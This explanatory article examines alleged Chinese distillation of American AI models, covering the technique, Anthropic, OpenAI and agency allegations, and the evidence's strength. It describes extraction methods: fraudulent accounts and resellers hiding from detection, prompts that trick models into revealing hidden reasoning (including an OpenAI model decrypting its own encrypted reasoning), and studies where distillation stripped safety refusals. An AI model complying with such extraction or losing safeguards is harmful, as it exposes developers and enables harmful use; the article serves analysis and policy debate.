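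The law allows Beijing to make demands of its citizens, but nobody showed that it demanded anything of Ding. He applied to the talent programme about a year and a half after he started copying, so the programme is a poor explanation for the theft. He seems to have wanted a successful startup and to have looked for government money wherever he could find it.

American investigators have also accused people wrongly. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began under the first Trump administration, led to a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin before the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Prosecutors accused one defendant, Anming Hu, of hiding Chinese ties from NASA. The judge acquitted him after finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency, as Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports.

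In April 2025 Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let it go to trial. In June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reports. Prosecutors can choose a case for doubtful reasons and still prove that the defendant stole the files.

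Broad suspicion of Chinese researchers would hurt American companies. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied leading AI researchers in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those with Chinese degrees could find good jobs in Beijing or Shenzhen. A famous precedent is Qian Xuesen, an American-trained aerospace engineer who left for China during the anti-communist scare of the 1950s and helped develop its first satellite and its intercontinental missiles. One of Ding's employees compared their own return to Qian's, and Ding asked him to drop the subject.

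Screening by nationality would also miss people. In October 2026, authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The suspect is a Saudi national, CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) reports.

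Ding's behaviour would have been a better warning sign than his nationality. While he was raising money in Beijing, he had an intern scan his badge at the office in California so that he seemed to be at work, while his laptop was connecting from China. Google had a system for detecting this kind of mismatch, but it failed to flag him.

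## How does training on another model's answers work?

In distillation, one model, the student, trains on answers from another, the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the technique as a common part of how developers now refine frontier models. The original form of distillation requires much more access to the teacher than a paying customer gets.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

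When a language model writes, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software around it picks one. A student model can learn from all these probabilities instead of only the token that was picked. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains the advantage with an example from image recognition. A model shown a photo of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". The student can learn from these probabilities that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

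Training software works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the student is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general loss for distillation, here with shorter symbols:

L = α · T² · KL(p, q) + (1 − α) · CE(y, q)

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of p times the natural logarithm of p/q, and it is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the correct token, y. The developer chooses α to set how much each part counts.

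Raising the temperature, T, flattens the probabilities in the first part of the formula, so unlikely tokens have more influence on the student's training. Flattening also weakens the training signal, and the factor T² makes up for that. The second part always uses a temperature of 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. With invented probabilities and a temperature of 1, the calculation looks like this:

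| Next token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.392 |
| bed | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| moon | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.104 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.344 |

If α is 1, the loss is 0.344. The push that training gives each token's score is p − q, which is +0.30 for "sofa", +0.05 for "bed" and −0.35 for "moon". At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities would become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14.

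Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training but only 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. This worked because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about which ones looked a bit like a 3.

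### What is lost when only the text is visible

Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this makes the original form of distillation impossible through a public interface. The copier instead collects prompts and the closed model's (the teacher's) answers, and uses them for supervised fine-tuning of another model (the student). *SODA* (2026) gives the loss for this simpler form as the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's whole answer.

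If the teacher writes "sofa" in the example above, the loss is −ln(0.40), or about 0.92, and training pushes "sofa" up by 0.60 and "bed" down by 0.20. But the teacher would answer the same prompt with "bed" a quarter of the time, and training would then push "bed" up and "sofa" down. Averaged over enough answers, the pushes match those from the full probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* makes the general point that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. A copier who sees only text can therefore learn the same thing, but needs more text because the signal is noisier.

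A greater loss is that the teacher can't grade the student's own work token by token. A student trained on the teacher's answers sees only situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation it wasn't trained on and may go further wrong with every step. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

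In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training penalizes the tokens to which the teacher assigns a very low probability, so the student can learn where its reasoning went wrong. Alibaba's Qwen team compared this method with reinforcement learning, starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

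Someone with the teacher's weights could use this method too, because they could run the teacher on their own chips and read every probability. They could also see its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *KDFP* (2026) notes that newer methods train the student to match these as well. A customer can show a closed model the student's half-finished work and ask for a correction, but the model returns more text rather than a score for every token.

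Training can be difficult even with the teacher's weights. The standard method assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies often don't. Researchers have developed ways around this, according to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026). A better teacher can also make a student worse if the two models work too differently. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two higher-scoring teachers each lowered a student's score on hard programming problems.

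### Four uses for a stronger model

CNAS describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model's outputs. Suppose the developer wants its student model to convert an old billing program from Java to Python without breaking any feature.

The developer can start with synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes. The developer asks the teacher to invent thousands of small billing programs, convert each one and write tests for the result. It can then use this material in both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

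Chain-of-thought extraction collects the teacher's reasoning as well as its finished code. The reasoning might show that the old program always rounds half a cent up, while Python's standard rounding function sometimes rounds it down. The finished code would contain a fix, but a student trained only on the code may not learn to look for the problem. Developers can also use the reasoning for pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. Even when the reasoning is hidden, users can trick some models into revealing it, according to CNAS.

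The developer may already have a large collection of conversions from public code. In data cleaning, the teacher removes duplicates and rejects conversions that have lost a feature, such as the late-fee calculation. The cleaned collection then goes into the same two training stages. The teacher can simply answer "keep" or "discard", so the student may never be trained on text the teacher wrote. Lambert calls most distillation "rather benign" processing of this sort, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

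Reward modelling provides the scores used in reinforcement learning. The student attempts the conversion itself, and the teacher grades the result. Tests can check whether the program runs, but a capable grader may also notice that it no longer handles refunds properly.

Lambert doubts that this last use contributes much. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that model graders are messy and that the strongest models are too expensive to use as teachers throughout reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation matters mostly in supervised fine-tuning and in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training.

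In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, also sees copied answers mainly as a "cold start". A student model must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can reward it, and good examples help it reach that point. After that, it has to learn from its own attempts. Beren notes that the cold start is optional, since DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without one, though less efficiently. His argument applies more to copied answers than to grading, because a student can learn from its own attempts while another model grades them. Lambert's point about cost is the better objection to grading.

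### How copiers avoid notice

Copiers hide the volume of their requests by mixing them with ordinary traffic and spreading them across proxy accounts and resellers. CNAS points out that if copiers reach models through several companies' services, each company sees only part of the activity.

Besides watching for suspicious accounts, a developer can make its model's answers less useful for training, for example by altering the reasoning the model shows. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested such defences on mathematics problems and found that a student model that concentrated on the most useful answers learned much more than earlier tests had suggested.

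Strong defences can also make a model less useful to honest customers. In one dataset that Allouah and colleagues examined, another team had rewritten a model's explanations to protect them, which cut the median length from 240 words to two.

### What does the student actually learn?

Training on fewer than a thousand answers can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek's R1 all 920 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 1983 to 2023 and collected one answer to each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that had only been pre-trained, on all of these answers, including the wrong ones. Its score on the 2024 competition rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. Other teams had trained three models from the same starting point using only reinforcement learning. The best of these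 scored 50.6% after practising on 17,000 problems.

The 920 answers probably didn't teach the student much new mathematics, since before the training it could already solve 46.9% of the 2024 problems when it had eight tries at each. The examples seem to have taught it to work longer and reconsider its steps. Its average answer grew from about 1,100 tokens to 14,000, with many more words like "wait" and "alternatively". This habit was useful outside mathematics too. The student's score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 34.9% to 60.0%.

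R1 shows its full reasoning, which makes it easier to copy than the leading closed models, so Allouah and colleagues also tried commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On school-level word problems, it scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52–55% after training on the commercial models' written-out solutions. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, since a starting score so close to zero suggests that the student had trouble giving answers in the expected form. On a harder mathematics test, it scored 12–16% after training on the solutions, compared with 11% after training on questions and final answers.

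Small student models can have trouble learning from long reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on either long or short solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. A student with 1.5 billion weights averaged 27.0% across five tests after learning from long solutions and 34.2% after short ones. A student with 32 billion weights did better with long solutions, averaging 73.0%, compared with 59.3% after short ones.

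In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated parts of that experiment and also compared each student's performance before and after distillation, which the original had not done. Most students got worse. Unlike the student in Hu and colleagues' experiment, they had already been through post-training, so they may have had more to lose. Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. Distillation helped consistently on 10 or 11 of them, depending on which teachers were compared. When one teacher was much better than another, its students usually did at least as well as the other's. A copier therefore gains most on tasks where the student is weak and the teacher is strong.

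A student may also fail to learn what a model achieves with a harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used teachers that called a model between 3 and 85 times for each problem. More calls nearly always improved the teacher, but a student with 1.7 billion weights showed no clear benefit from them and performed worse than the teacher, while a student with 4 billion weights outperformed it.

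The effect of size is also clear when the teacher is a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four Qwen models trained on its answers:

| Model | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
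| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates from what it calls weak evidence that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad capabilities several times over. The estimated reduction is a hundredfold or more on the MATH test but only several-fold on GPQA, so a single test can give a very misleading figure. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often fall behind on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

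None of these experiments measures how much copying contributed to a particular Chinese frontier model. CNAS says that measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the model nor the data.

### Why might the safeguards disappear?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A student learns from the answers the copier collects. A copier who wants a model that is better at programming has little reason to ask about weapons, so the training set may contain no refusals. The student may already have safeguards from earlier training, but further training can weaken them.

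*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) reports that a student model trained only on a medical model's harmless answers responded unsafely to 86% of harmful prompts. The rate was 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student before training. The training failed to pass on the teacher's safeguards and removed some of the student's own.

Distillation also made general-purpose models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones using about 15,000 harmless instructions. On one safety test, the share of harmful requests the smaller Llama model complied with rose from 12% to 40%. On another, the smaller Gemma model's rate rose from 16% to 51%.

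Much of the damage to the Gemma student seems to come from fine-tuning in the usual chat format, whoever wrote the answers. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same instructions without a teacher, it complied with 53% of requests. When they used a teacher but left out the special markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's, it complied with only 19%. The Llama student, however, was damaged more with a teacher than without one.

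Training a student model on a teacher's safe answers does not reliably make it safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became easier to misuse after this kind of training. Students can also acquire unwanted traits without anyone intending it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier research in which a student picked up a modified teacher's hidden traits from data unrelated to those traits.

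Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* warns that the original developer's safeguards "do not necessarily transfer" to a copy. The experiments support this cautious claim but don't show that every copied model is unsafe. Jahan and Sun, as well as Budathoki and colleagues, tested student models with at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. A developer can also give its student new safety training after distillation, if it is willing to pay for it.

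## What evidence shows that Chinese companies copied American models?

Most of the evidence comes from American companies' records of who used their models and what they asked for. These records are strong evidence that Chinese developers collected the models' answers on a large scale, but they can't show which answers were used to train which model. Researchers and officials have also looked for signs of copying in the Chinese models, but those signs are much harder to interpret.

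### What did Anthropic find in its records?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company said it had "high confidence" about who was behind each campaign, citing network addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors behave the same way on their platforms.

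DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its requests are the hardest to explain as ordinary use. In some, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the step-by-step reasoning that might have led there. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, as a reward model would. DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. The accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

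Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. It concentrated on programming, data analysis and the use of software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic identified the company by matching the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic also checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary programmers also like to try the newest model, so the switch is consistent with copying but would not prove it without the other evidence.

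In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of running the largest known campaign against it, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven developers, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) on the security news site The Hacker News. A summary of that article on the news site ClawBeat names five of them: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI).

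The September figures for Alibaba below come from the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Those for Moonshot and DeepSeek come from *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
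| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | See above |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | See above |
| June 2026 | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None reported |

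### What do these numbers count?

In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Washington think tank SCSP gives a combined figure of at least 44.8 million exchanges for February and June, but warns that these are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Adding the September figures would be riskier because the two periods for Alibaba overlap by more than a month, so some exchanges may be counted twice.

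The figures for Alibaba also show very different patterns of use. In the June campaign, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which one programmer could easily produce. In September, Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account. That suggests automated software, or accounts that many people shared.

Anthropic says that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic did not explain in its February post how it separated the two. If it counted some of the unrelated customers' requests as distillation, its totals are too high, but its evidence about who was behind the accounts could still be right.

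The February and September figures for DeepSeek measure different activity, so the increase does not mean it copied 80 times as much. The February figure, 150,000 exchanges, covered prompts that Anthropic said were designed to produce training material. The September figure, 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, came from the alleged rerouting of DeepSeek's own customers' conversations to Claude.

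A company might reroute its customers' conversations to another company's model to give them better answers, or because it was short of computing power. This becomes distillation only if the company trains on the answers, as Anthropic alleges. Real customers' questions would be useful for training because they show what people want from a model. But a count of rerouted conversations doesn't measure how many were used for training.

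### Do other companies report the same thing?

OpenAI had made similar accusations before Anthropic's September report. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged in a February letter to the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distil its models. OpenAI said that most of the hostile activity it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that by April both OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

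OpenAI later described one campaign in more detail. It noticed low-level activity on 1 July 2026. The activity grew, and on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. These numbers are small compared with Anthropic's, but the users were seeking something more valuable than ordinary answers.

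The users wanted the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. They copied an encrypted version of it from one conversation, pasted it into another, and asked the model to decrypt it into plain text. The model complied, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke the company's encryption or got into its databases. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, which makes the description of the method more credible but doesn't show who used it.

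OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and says it is unclear whether the rest was related. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

OpenAI had been more cautious in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that month that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on the company's outputs. He could easily have joined in the criticism, since the White House had just accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic. His restraint makes it a little more likely that OpenAI had found evidence by September.

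The campaign probably contributed little to Kimi K3, however, because it peaked more than a week after Moonshot released the model. Moonshot could have used any reasoning it collected for a later version.

Google has also disclosed a campaign of over 100,000 prompts but did not tie it to a named actor. The disclosure supports the general claim that people try to extract American models' abilities, but it is not further evidence against any particular Chinese company.

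### Does buying from a reseller prove distillation?

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A market has grown up to provide ways around this restriction.

A transfer station passes its customers' requests through many accounts, so the American company sees the reseller's account and network address, but not the customer's. When the company bans one account, the reseller switches to another. Some resellers spread requests across the company's own service and several cloud platforms, so blocking one route does not cut off access.

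The NSA, CISA and the FBI report that Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which reduces the cost of each answer. The agencies recommend comparing the number of subscriptions with usage and watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and API keys.

But someone who buys from a transfer station isn't necessarily copying the model. A programmer in Shanghai who wants help with an app has as much reason to use one as a rival developer does. SCSP also says that these stations provide access, and that their presence doesn't prove every customer is distilling.

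Even an AI company may want the model mainly as a tool. The three agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and improve its own software, and tried to trick the program into treating itself as a MiniMax product. This would break Anthropic's rules, but it is different from training a rival model on Claude's answers, which the agencies also accuse MiniMax of doing.

The content of the requests is better evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of slight variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set.

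The resale market can also hide copying from the records. According to ClawBeat, some developers bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. A company that did this could copy Claude without sending it a single request, and the records would show only ordinary conversations. So Anthropic's figures could include some people who weren't copying and miss some companies that were.

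### What do the American security agencies allege?

The joint advisory of September 2026, the most detailed official account, accuses six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024.

| Company | When | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Distilled 12 listed Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3, for skills including legal work, writing and use as an agent |
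| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Distilled Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming, customer service dialogue and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Distilled reasoning and programming skills from Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Distilled Claude 4 and GPT-5 models to improve the programming and agent skills of its Step 4 model |
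| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, and also copied from Claude Opus |

The agencies seem to have had more evidence than the American companies' records. They say that the copiers switch automatically to another route when one fails and use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect answers that a provider has deliberately made worse. A provider might infer the switching from its traffic, but it would have trouble seeing how a copier checks answers after receiving them. The agencies do not identify their source, which could be intelligence, an informant or a document.

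### Do the advisory's dates make sense?

Release dates are one of the few parts of the advisory that outsiders can check, and at least nine of the 12 American models on the DeepSeek list came out too late to help train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At most three of the listed models were available by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", a name that doesn't exactly match any OpenAI product.

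DeepSeek kept updating both models, however, and the later versions explain much of the list.

| American models on the list | Released | DeepSeek version they could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews | February to April 2025 | The updated R1 of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, from August 2025 |
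| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | Possibly V3.1, which followed about two weeks later, or V3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, from December 2025 |

But the agencies say that DeepSeek did all this "between late 2024 and mid-2025", and Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until August and September 2025. The dates conflict even if the agencies meant a later version of R1. They may have combined a list of models from a longer investigation with dates from an earlier part of it. Such a careless mistake would not be evidence that DeepSeek is innocent, but the list is poor support for the claim most readers would take from it, that DeepSeek built the first R1 from these models.

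MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. MiniMax released an updated version, M2.1, in December, so a later model could again explain the entry.

Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have downloaded that model and trained on its answers without a false account or a reseller. Another model appears twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, "Nano Banana". The list appears to be a record of every American model name that investigators came across, and some names are much more incriminating than others.

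### Did Moonshot use Fable to train Kimi K3?

This is the advisory's most striking claim because it links a specific Chinese model to the best American model of the time. Shen reported that a Moonshot employee had already mocked the idea in July, because K3 launched only 15 days after Fable became public.

The period may have been longer. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates restrictions on Fable to 12 June, two days after Anthropic's letter, which implies that at least some people could use the model before then. If Moonshot was among them, it could have begun collecting answers more than a month before K3's launch. Anthropic's September report also mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

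That makes the claim possible but doesn't prove that Fable's answers went into K3. Proving it would take Moonshot's training data, its internal records or testimony from someone who worked on the model. Kratsios's allegation about an internal distillation platform suggests that the government may have such evidence, but it has not published any.

### Do the models give themselves away?

A Chinese model trained on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers might have picked up some of their patterns. The most obvious sign is getting its own name wrong. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users posted answers in which it called itself ChatGPT.

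A model may call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, and a developer that scrapes the web for pre-training collects these along with everything else. Its model may then learn that "I am ChatGPT" is a likely answer to "Who are you?" American models have made the same kind of mistake. In 2023, Google's Gemini answered some questions in Chinese by claiming to be Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

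If an answer from the Kimi chatbot identifies the model as Claude, that may be accurate, because Moonshot has allegedly rerouted users' questions to Claude. In that case, the answer would be good evidence of rerouting but would not show how Moonshot trained its own model. To test that, researchers would have to download Kimi's weights and run the model on their own machines.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure signs of distillation systematically. They looked for contradictions in models' answers about their own identity, such as who had developed them, and compared how closely different models' answers resembled each other. Most of the well-known models they tested showed a high degree of distillation by these measures. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

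Both closed and open models scored high, and the exceptions included a Chinese model, so the result doesn't clearly separate American originals from Chinese copies. Two models can also give similar answers because they learned from the same public text, or because their developers hired people to write the same kind of polite, well-organised reply.

Lee and colleagues also found that base models, which have only been through pre-training, showed more signs of distillation than models after post-training. Developers mostly use copied answers in post-training, so one might expect deliberate copying to produce the opposite pattern. AI-generated text from the web is a natural explanation, since models learn from it during pre-training. However, some developers also use another model's text in pre-training, and post-training usually teaches a model its correct name, which would hide one sign of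 distillation. The study came out in July 2025, a year before K3, so it has no bearing on the Fable claim.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also spoken of watermarks. Here, a watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in its model's text, for example by making the model choose certain words slightly more often. Readers wouldn't notice, but a student model trained on enough of the text could pick up the same preference. Someone who knew the pattern could then look for it in the student's answers.

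A match in a good watermark test would be much stronger evidence of copying than a model getting its own name wrong. It would also be less likely to come from text on the web, especially if the developer had put a particular watermark only into answers for suspicious accounts. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so independent researchers could run the test themselves if Anthropic gave them the pattern. They would need to report how often the same pattern turns up in models that nobody suspects of copying, and a politician's statement that watermarks exist cannot replace those results.

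### Which findings are strongest?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government all have something to gain from their accusations. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they name, and the government is trying to stay ahead of China in AI. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how many people greeted Anthropic's February accusations with scepticism or mockery. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The complaint about hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek's researchers sent the requests.

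A more serious problem is that the raw logs are not public. Anthropic said it was publishing its February findings to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released only totals, a description of its methods and one prompt that approximates the real ones. Companies have good reasons to protect customers' conversations and to avoid teaching copiers how to escape detection. They could still let an independent auditor inspect the logs in private.

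With those limits in mind, the findings rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. **People in China use American models on a large scale despite the restrictions.** Anthropic, OpenAI and three security agencies all report this, and the existence of a resale market makes it unsurprising.
2. **DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected answers for training.** Anthropic describes requests that make little sense for any other purpose and says it linked accounts to staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI has separate records and also accuses these companies. The two accusations are not fully independent, because American developers share information about such campaigns, but it is unlikely that both companies are wrong about all three.
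3. **Alibaba ran the largest campaign.** The numbers are enormous, and the security agencies accuse Alibaba too. But Anthropic's June letter blamed "operators affiliated with" the company, which is a looser connection than accounts traced to particular researchers. The exact totals deserve less confidence than the claim that a campaign took place.
4. **Moonshot used Fable's answers to train Kimi K3.** The dates allow it and the government says it happened. Nobody has published evidence that connects the answers to the finished model.
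5. **The models' own behaviour reveals that their developers copied.** Wrong names and similar answers have too many innocent explanations. A published watermark test could move this finding close to the top of the list.

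## How much of China's progress comes from copying?

Copying probably saves Chinese developers a good deal of time and computing power, but no public evidence shows that it accounts for most of their progress. Estimates are rough because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be today if their developers had never trained them on answers from American models. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman recommend sanctions on the companies involved, but even they call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed".

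### The experiment nobody has published

The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the copied answers. Outsiders lack the model and the data, and CNAS points out that the copied answers are spread across several American companies' systems. Cost is another obstacle. CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that a large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

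A Chinese developer has everything it needs to run a cheaper version of the test on a small model. Some have probably done so, because developers commonly train a model with and without a batch of data to decide whether to keep it. But a company accused of copying has little reason to publish the results.

The result would also depend on what, if anything, replaced the copied answers. The developer could train on less data, use answers from its own models, or pay experts to write new ones. Copying would look most valuable if nothing replaced the missing answers. A test with replacements would better reflect what would happen if American companies managed to cut off access, since the developer would then look for a substitute.

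Leaving out one company's copied answers wouldn't remove all American influence either, because the web is full of text that American models wrote. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has copied a skill, others can learn it from that developer's model. A Chinese model could therefore benefit from Claude even if its developer had never sent Claude a request.

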